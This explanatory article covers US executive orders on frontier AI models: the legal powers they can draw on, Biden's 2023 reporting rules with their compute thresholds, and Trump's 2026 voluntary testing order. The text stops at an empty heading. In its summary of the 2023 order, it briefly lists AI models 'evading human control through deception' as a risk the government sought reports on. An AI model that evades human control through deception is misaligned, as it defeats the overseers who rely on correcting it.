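# US executive orders on frontier AI models: what they can require, what the government can see, and what it can do

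## Executive orders, frontier models and the agencies involved

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. Two presidents have used such orders to learn about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, which a handful of private companies build. In October 2023, Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from the developers. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In June 2026, he signed his own order, which invites developers to let officials examine a model before its release. Neither order gave any agency the power to stop a release.

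### What an executive order is

Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, though hardly anyone disputes that they have it. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, traces them to George Washington, who asked the heads of his departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. One of the first executive orders was therefore a demand for information from the president's own subordinates. Later presidents used them to desegregate the armed forces and to intern Japanese Americans, as well as for routine business such as setting up advisory committees.

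John F. Kennedy set out the usual procedure for issuing executive orders in a 1962 order. A draft goes to the president's budget office, which sends it to the agencies for comment, commonly in three rounds. Justice Department lawyers then check that it is legal, the Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors, and the president signs it. Presidents have skipped these steps for some important orders, and there is no legal consequence for doing so. Most signed orders then appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

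Agencies obey an executive order because the president heads the executive branch. A private company does not work for the president, so an order can bind it only through some other source of law, which in domestic matters is nearly always a statute. Congress passes a law that gives the president or an agency some power over companies. The president's order then tells an agency to use that power, and the agency issues a rule or demand that companies must obey. Richards gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. He found that meat and poultry met the law's criteria and gave the Secretary of Agriculture his powers to prioritise food contracts and require companies to perform them.

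Trump's AI order of June 2026, Order 14409, has no such statute behind it. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its authority. It therefore says that officials "shall" do various things, most of them within 30 or 60 days, while developers "would be able to" take part. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, an essay in the online law journal Just Security, argues that Trump could not lawfully have required a licence for new models without an existing or new statute, and that the courts would have blocked him at once if he had tried.

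A president can usually revoke a predecessor's executive orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a notice telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on a power it gave the president.

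An order that remains in force may still achieve little. In his first week in office, Obama ordered the closure of the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which was still open fifteen years later. Funding is a common obstacle, because an order cannot provide money that Congress has not appropriated. Order 14409 directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Treasury had made no specific request to fund it for the 2027 fiscal year.

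### The orders by date

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Order 14110, which includes compulsory reporting by developers of the largest models.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it, through an order titled *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Order 14409, which sets up voluntary government access to some models before release.
- 29 September 2026: Trump signs an order that makes "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI.

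Trump also signed AI orders in July and December 2025, on data centres, federal purchasing and state AI laws among other subjects.

The September 2026 order changes the term agencies use for AI but has not, so far, changed any law. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, as far as the law permits, but need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set, which covers spam filters as well as frontier models. In the industry, by contrast, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's. Stanciuc (2026) reported in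 *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition to Congress.

The renaming also illustrates whom an executive order reaches. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same. The term has persisted even inside the executive branch. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on official pages in December, including an Energy Department announcement in which half of the twelve science projects listed still had "AI" in their descriptions. This reference keeps the term AI, which the statutes and both orders on frontier models use.

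### From training to release

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. A model can have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

Training produces a model's weights, which start as random numbers. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, working through much of the public internet as well as books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, a program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Training can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Some laws and orders apply only when training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. This threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the number of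 operations before training starts, but the number only roughly predicts the model's ability.

In a second phase, the developer trains the model further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks whose results a computer can check. This teaches the model to follow instructions, work through long jobs with software tools, and refuse some requests.

Developers don't directly program a model's abilities, so they have to test it to find out what it can do. Testers give it exam questions or have it try to break into simulated computer networks. They also attack its safeguards, which are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. This is called red-teaming. The results depend a good deal on how hard the testers try. If a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time.

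The company's own engineers may by then be using the model to write code and run experiments. Such internal deployment can start well before customers get the model, and some models are only ever used internally. Outsiders have little way of knowing about it. Order 14409 lets developers approach the government about models "under development", but its access period covers up to 30 days before the planned release to trusted partners (the organisations that receive a model before everyone else), regardless of when the company's staff began using the model.

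When a company releases a proprietary model, the weights stay on servers that the company or its cloud provider controls. Customers use the model over the internet, and the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. A company that releases an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download. It cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Biden's order includes this risk of removal in its call for public comment on such models (Federal Register, 2023).

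A customer of a proprietary model therefore sees little beyond its inputs and outputs. The company guards the weights because a rival or foreign government that copied them would have the product. It guards the training data because they are expensive to assemble and would reveal much of its method. Developers publish summaries of their test results with most major releases, but they largely decide what to include.

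Officials start out knowing almost as little about a frontier model as customers do. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies that join the 2026 framework may face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". These are roughly the things an official cannot learn by opening an account. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading US developers, gave the government access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover other frontier developers or make the testing public.

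### The agencies

Five agencies matter most here.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, runs export controls. It can require a company to get a licence before it sends a technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals.
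- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Its director decides which models are covered frontier models, the label in Order 14409 for models with advanced cyber capabilities.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian agencies. Its binding directives apply to those agencies and not to companies.
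- The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws and shares responsibility with the NSA and CISA for designing the voluntary framework.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which Trump's orders call the Department of War. Order 14409 gives the leading roles to security agencies and the Treasury, and lists NIST only among the bodies they must consult. It doesn't mention CAISI, where the government's civilian model testers work, or BIS, which became very important ten days later.

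### Visibility and leverage

Discussions of "oversight" tend to conflate visibility and leverage. Visibility is what the government can find out about a model, its training, its safeguards and its use. Leverage is what the government can make a developer do, by law or by pressure.

The Commerce Department's record suggests that access to information about a model does not bring the power to act on it. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* recalls that Biden's order required developers of certain very large models to notify the government before training and to share their red-teaming results with the department. An official could have learned from those results that a model was alarmingly good at designing a weapon, but the order gave that official no power to block its release.

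On 12 June 2026, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, the same department issued an export control directive ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own non-US staff, from using two models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's citizenship overnight, so it switched both models off for everyone. Export rules do not require the department to test a model before restricting it.

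Under the 2026 order, a developer can decline even to show officials its model. A second essay in Just Security objects that a voluntary regime cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound". To compel a developer to share information or to act in a certain way, a president needs a statute that allows it.

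## The legal powers an order can draw on

### The steel seizure test

Courts still judge presidents' orders by a test from *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills before a strike could shut them. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

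Later courts have relied more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

- Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus everything Congress can delegate, and he will usually win.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on circumstances.
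- The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a power of seizure in labour disputes and decided against it. It had also passed laws that let the government take property under certain conditions, which Truman had not met. One of these was the Defense Production Act, then less than two years old. Truman's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let the title containing the Act's seizure power lapse on 30 June 1953, according to the notes in the compiled statute, *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950).

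A company that challenges an AI order will therefore first ask which statute supports it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, but that existing laws might authorize parts of one. It lists the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising.

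### The Defense Production Act

*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three working parts of the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets him support production with loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains the general provisions, including section 705, which lets the government collect information. Biden used section 705 for his reporting requirement.

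The section lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no agency already has adequate data.

The information must be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, so it must relate to national defence. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence, and BIS has long used it for compulsory surveys of defence suppliers. The required link is fairly loose, because the Act defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, as well as military production. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for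 the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition" that administrations of both parties have used to subsidise favoured industries. The same breadth helps a president who wants reports on frontier models. A model that can break into a power company's computers clearly bears on critical infrastructure, but it is harder to argue that every model above some compute threshold does.

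Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips. Its executives would worry more about prison and about a court order enforcing a subpoena, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt.

As of 5 December 2026, section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. A stopgap funding act moved the expiry date from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The act passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 and became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the few provisions that never expire, and section 705 is not among them.

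Last-minute renewals are normal for this law. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years: from October 1990 to August 1991, and from October to November 2025. If the Act lapsed again, the government could point out that section 705 grants its power for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect. A company would reply that the expiry clause ends section 705 too. A pending House bill would extend the Act until September 2031. A committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

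Title I would give a president more leverage than section 705 because it lets him make a company do work as well as answer questions. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act, an essay in the national security publication Lawfare concluded that he probably meant Title I and called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII. The essay added that Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but that each demand under Title I needs its own legal analysis.

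### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president control dealings in which foreigners have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents have declared dozens of these emergencies, and courts seldom question them. The law then allows nine kinds of action, including investigating and prohibiting transactions, according to a Federalist Society case summary. The president can also demand records and reports about those transactions. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

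These powers are strong but poorly suited to regulating a domestic developer. A company that trains a model in Texas and tests it on its own staff may not be dealing with any foreigner. The government could point to foreign shareholders or future customers, and courts have read "interest" broadly in sanctions cases, but it would be a stretch to cover every developer that way. The law is better suited to collecting information about foreign users of American technology. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), took its definitions for foreign resellers of cloud computing from a January 2021 order, which rested on a declared emergency over malicious cyber activity.

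Even if the government does find a foreign transaction, an exemption limits what it can do. Since 1988 the law has barred presidents from using it to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress gave examples such as publications, films and artworks, and in 1994 it clarified that the exemption applies regardless of format or medium. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption when they blocked parts of Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, because its users exchange videos and other such materials across borders.

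A model's answers are text, images and code, so they look much like informational materials. The weights are harder to classify. A developer could compare them to a book because they derive largely from published text, but the government would argue that they work like a machine. The exemption also excludes some items whose export is controlled under other laws for reasons such as weapons proliferation.

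The Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) that the president's power to "regulate" imports under the 1977 law does not include taxing them. Trump had used the law to impose tariffs, which he justified by drug trafficking and trade deficits. The ruling does not directly protect AI developers, since the statute includes the words "investigate" and "prohibit" but does not mention tariffs. But six justices refused to read a general verb as authorising a major new programme, even in a declared emergency. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* found that none of the opinions, including Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent, treated the president's role in foreign affairs as an independent source of power.

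Another essay in Lawfare considered whether a president could use the emergency law, the Defense Production Act or the Communications Act of 1934 to make developers submit to vetting. It concluded that only the Defense Production Act deserved much attention. Two other powers matter for particular purposes, though neither is a general power to approve new models. Export control law can restrict who receives a model. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the commission order companies to file special reports, as it did in January 2024 with Anthropic, OpenAI and three larger companies about their AI partnerships.

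### What a company could argue in court

A developer's lawyers would probably begin with the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive decides something of vast economic or political significance. Courts have used it mostly against agencies, but Chief Justice John Roberts applied it to a president in the tariff case, writing that there is "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" (Reason, 2026). A developer could argue that AI is at least as important as tariffs, and that Congress was not thinking of AI in 1950 or 1977.

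The government could answer that Roberts did not have a majority on this point. Only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him, and Barnett and Blackman's (2026) edited text of *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* marks the passages that lacked a majority. The six justices in the majority "fractured sharply" over the doctrine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) goes further and describes the doctrine as more tenuous after the case. But the split is of limited help to the government, because the three liberal justices also ruled against Trump without relying on the doctrine. The government's better answer is that Congress clearly authorized the president to require reports in section 705, and that a report is a modest demand.

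Developers could also object that a reporting order violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the reports forced them to express opinions on contested subjects. An order to describe a model's "risks to society" might fail for the same reason. The government would reply that the size of a training run is a plain fact, and that companies routinely give agencies facts about their taxes, finances and pollution. It could add that a confidential report doesn't make the company say anything in public. The objection is therefore weak when an order demands numbers, but stronger when it demands the company's judgement.

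The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises and records. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners could not seek a neutral review before complying. The Court has allowed surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms, but AI is not among them. The government would rely on *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which upheld an agency's demand for compliance reports. Such a demand is lawful if the agency has authority to make it, the request is reasonably definite and the information is relevant. A written request that a company can contest before a judge would usually be lawful, but it would be much harder to defend sending officials to a data centre to copy files.

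The leading case on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research data to sell its pesticides, and it objected when the law let the agency use the data to assess rivals' products and publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Whether there was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, and breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 Monsanto knew that the agency might use or disclose the data and submitted it anyway in exchange for the right to sell, so there was no taking.

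A developer would argue that its training methods and weights are trade secrets worth billions of dollars. The government would reply that section 705 restricts disclosure of information that a company submits in confidence, and makes wilful breaches a crime. It could also cite *Monsanto*, in which the company could seek compensation afterwards but could not stop the programme in advance. The government would find it harder to argue that developers accept disclosure as a condition of doing business. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit that could justify taking part of the crop, and a developer could make the same argument about permission to sell a chatbot.

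### Three hypothetical orders

Suppose a president orders developers to report every training run above a compute threshold, including its size, its location and the results of any safety tests already done. Section 705 explicitly authorises reports, so the order probably falls in Jackson's strongest category. The information is mostly factual, the company can contest the demand in court, and the statute protects its secrets. The main weakness is the link to national defence. A developer could argue that Congress wanted surveys of the defence industry, not a permanent reporting duty on makers of consumer software. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, criticised Biden for basing his testing and reporting rules on a "Cold War-era law". Trump revoked Biden's order before any court had ruled on the argument. The government would probably win if the Act had not lapsed.

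Suppose a president orders developers to hand over each new model for testing before release. Section 705 offers some support, because it covers inspection of property as well as records. But inspecting a company's property usually means looking at something, while a month of tests means running the model thousands of times and producing information that did not exist before. The government could make a narrower demand, such as supervised access to the model on the company's own servers. Demanding a copy of the weights would require a very broad reading of "inspection".

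The president could also use Title I to place a priority contract for access to the model and require the developer to fill it. But Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, and an unreleased model is arguably such an item. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether Congress had authorised the testing order or had said nothing about it. If Congress had said nothing, the order would fall in Jackson's twilight zone.

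Demanding a copy of the weights also raises stronger constitutional objections than demanding a report, because it looks more like a search and seizure. A leak would do more damage, since a thief could run the model immediately, and compensation might not help much if a rival already had the product. Compelled speech becomes a minor issue, because the government would mainly want access rather than a statement. A court might well uphold supervised testing for models with serious military or cyber uses but reject a demand for every developer's weights.

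Finally, a president might forbid developers to release a model until an agency approves it. Section 705 would not support such an order, because it lets officials ask questions and carry out inspections but not stop a sale. The emergency law could perhaps support a ban on some foreign transactions, subject to the exemption for informational materials, but it would not obviously reach an American company that sells to American customers.

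That leaves Title I, which lets the president allocate materials and services as well as prioritise contracts. There is a partial precedent from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to stop exports of certain masks and gloves unless it approved them. But the country was desperately short of masks at the time. The president can control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that it is "scarce and critical" and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A finished model is not scarce in that sense, since a developer can serve more customers by adding chips. The purpose would also differ, because FEMA held back masks that Americans needed, while an agency would hold back a dangerous model to keep people from using it.

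Of the three hypothetical orders, this one is also the most exposed to the major questions doctrine, since it would give officials control over the products of a huge industry. Judges who dislike the doctrine could still reject the order because no statute mentions such a power. A developer could even argue that the order falls in Jackson's weakest category, because Congress has discussed AI licensing and has not enacted it. That argument is less convincing than it was in 1952, when Congress had chosen another method by law, which is stronger evidence of its intent than failing to pass a bill.

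The free speech objection also changes, because a rule against publishing without official permission is a prior restraint, which courts treat with particular suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt judicial review. The government would reply that a model is a functional product, more like an aircraft than a film. Courts have not settled that question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Even if the government won that argument, it would still need a statute authorizing the rule.

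The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would narrow Title I further, allowing a president to use its priority powers only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president can declare a national emergency himself, so this requirement would be a modest obstacle to a determined president, but it would force him to state his reasons.

### Whether Order 14409 could have created a licence

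Order 14409 resembles the hypothetical testing order but is not compulsory. As Just Security argues, the order could not have created a licence without invoking a statute, and even a Supreme Court majority sympathetic to Trump would not "rush to bless" one that lacked an arguable basis in law.

The conclusion seems right, but the missing citation is only part of the reason. Government lawyers could have looked for a suitable statute later, though they could not have used the emergency law that way, because the National Emergencies Act requires the president to name the provisions he intends to use before he exercises emergency powers. Citing the Defense Production Act would have supported a demand for reports but, for the reasons above, probably not a licence.

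Under the order's text in the Federal Register, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reads the order as barring the government from making the framework mandatory, but the wording is narrower. It stops an agency from relying on that section to create such a requirement, and leaves Trump free to sign a different order. A later clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls, as it did ten days later. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this step turned the voluntary framework into "de facto licensing" without explicit authority from Congress.

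The tariff case suggests that courts might not have stopped a compulsory scheme at once. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions while the government appealed (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026, by which time the government had collected more than $200 billion. Similarly, a developer could spend months complying with an approval order before courts struck it down, and a few months is a long time to keep a frontier model off the market.

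## Compulsory reporting under the 2023 order

Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were building the most capable models or planned to. Section 4.2 sets out this requirement and invokes the Defense Production Act, which gives fairly solid support for such a demand. Companies had to disclose their training plans, security measures and test results, but they did not need approval to train or sell a model.

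### What companies had to disclose

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register text defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model that was able to help with a weapon counted even if its safeguards made it refuse every such request.

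A company that was developing such a model, or had shown an intent to, had to report "on an ongoing basis" about:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- how the model performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

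The order required NIST to write guidance on red-teaming, which the test results companies reported would then have to follow. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested its model's knowledge of biology therefore had no biological results to report, and section 4.2 did not require it to run such tests. The section also did not set a pass mark or a waiting period.

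### The thresholds

The definition depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows before training. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and supplied temporary ones. BIS, which handled the reporting for the department, later proposed keeping most of the temporary conditions.

| | Order 14110 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
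| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second, in one or more data centres |

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The threshold for models trained on sequences such as DNA is a thousand times lower, presumably because these models are much smaller and even a small one might help someone design a pathogen.

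Developers can estimate the operations in a training run with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Two examples fall on either side of the general threshold:

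- A model with 400 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold, so the developer need not report it.
- A model with 1 trillion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the developer must report it.

The first example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The second example assumes that the model uses all its parameters for each token. Many recent models use only some of them, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion for each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, well below the threshold.

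The cluster threshold was a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their top speed because chips sit idle until data arrives and some chips fail. At 40 per cent of top speed, the same job takes about 29 days. The threshold therefore covered anyone with the hardware to train a reportable model in about a month.

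Smaller clusters can also reach the general threshold if they run for longer. At the same efficiency, a cluster half as fast would need about 58 days, which is not long by industry standards. According to Epoch AI, the longest frontier training runs were on course to last nine months by around 2027. The biological threshold is much easier to reach. A cluster with one hundredth of the threshold speed could perform 10^23 operations in under three days.

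### The survey and the quarterly rule

BIS made its first demands on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The answers are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much BIS learned from them.

A single survey did not amount to reporting "on an ongoing basis", so in September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The process would have worked as follows:

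1. Every January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months.
2. BIS would reply with questions about training, weights and red-teaming, as well as anything else about the model's safety or its risks to national security. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to complete them. It would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
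4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this for seven quarters in a row and could then stop writing.

The rule covered American companies and their foreign branches, universities, US citizens and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds and that the survey would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, the work of two or three full-time employees.

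Under the quarterly schedule, a company could have released a model before BIS received any answers about it. If a company filed its notice on 15 April, then decided to train a large model and did so in May, BIS would first hear of it on 15 July. Even if BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers would not be due until mid-August. Companies usually plan their largest runs further ahead, so the six-month forecast would have covered most of them. It was more likely to miss a second round of training on an existing model, which is easier to start at short notice.

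Because BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, it had to explain why the defence industry needed this information. It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software would build dual-use foundation models into their products, so officials needed to know how many companies could supply such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. BIS also wanted to prepare the industry for enemies who used similar models to develop weapons.

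BIS mostly had supportive responses in mind, such as encouraging companies to develop particular kinds of model or investing in defence suppliers. It also mentioned counteracting dangerous capabilities and ensuring adequate safeguards, but the rule gave it no means to do either. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds.

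### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The quarterly rule would not have covered a company in Beijing or Dubai that rented American chips over the internet. Biden's order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to address this, telling the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report such customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the requirement on 29 January in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

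Under this proposal, an American cloud provider would have 15 days to report a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. It would also give the estimated number of computing operations in the training run, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. The provider would have to describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any serious breaches in the previous four years. A provider knows how many chips a customer has rented, but it would have to ask the customer for most of the other information.

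Foreign resellers of American cloud services would send the same information to the provider, which would pass it on to the department. The proposal treated wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a provider could not escape the duty by failing to ask questions. In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model.

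The order's temporary test for foreign customers was weaker than the one for American developers. It applied only if the customer used more than 10^26 operations to train the model and did so on a single-site cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. A customer could rent a cluster with half that capacity for two months and pass 10^26 operations without meeting the test. The department could have closed this gap by setting its own technical conditions, but the proposal left them for later.

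This proposal did give the government some leverage, drawn from Trump's January 2021 order on malicious cyber activity. The Secretary of Commerce could bar or restrict cloud accounts for a foreign person who had repeatedly used American services for such activity, or for customers in a country with many such users. Providers would have 180 days to apply a restriction, which would last up to a year unless the secretary extended it.

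To impose a restriction, the secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to link the foreign customer or its country to malicious cyber activity. A report that the customer was training a very large model would not have been enough. The proposal also left out foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Some commenters on an earlier BIS notice, issued in 2021, doubted that identity checks would work at all, since skilled hackers know how to evade them.

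### After the rescission

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not finalised either rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the cloud proposal as "not yet enacted", based on a copy from March 2025. In February 2026, more than a year after the comment period closed, a tracker of federal rules still listed BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal.

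The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports, but it did not remove the legal power to ask for them. BIS had based its authority on the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating the president's powers under the Act to the Commerce Department. While the Act remains in force, BIS could probably send developers another survey without a new order from the president. Similarly, the proposed identity checks for direct customers of American cloud companies rested on the January 2021 order, which Trump did not revoke in January 2025, but the duty to report foreign training runs came from Biden's order.

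The 10^26 threshold also appeared in a January 2025 export control framework, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecasting paper. The framework included a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

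### How many models are above the threshold

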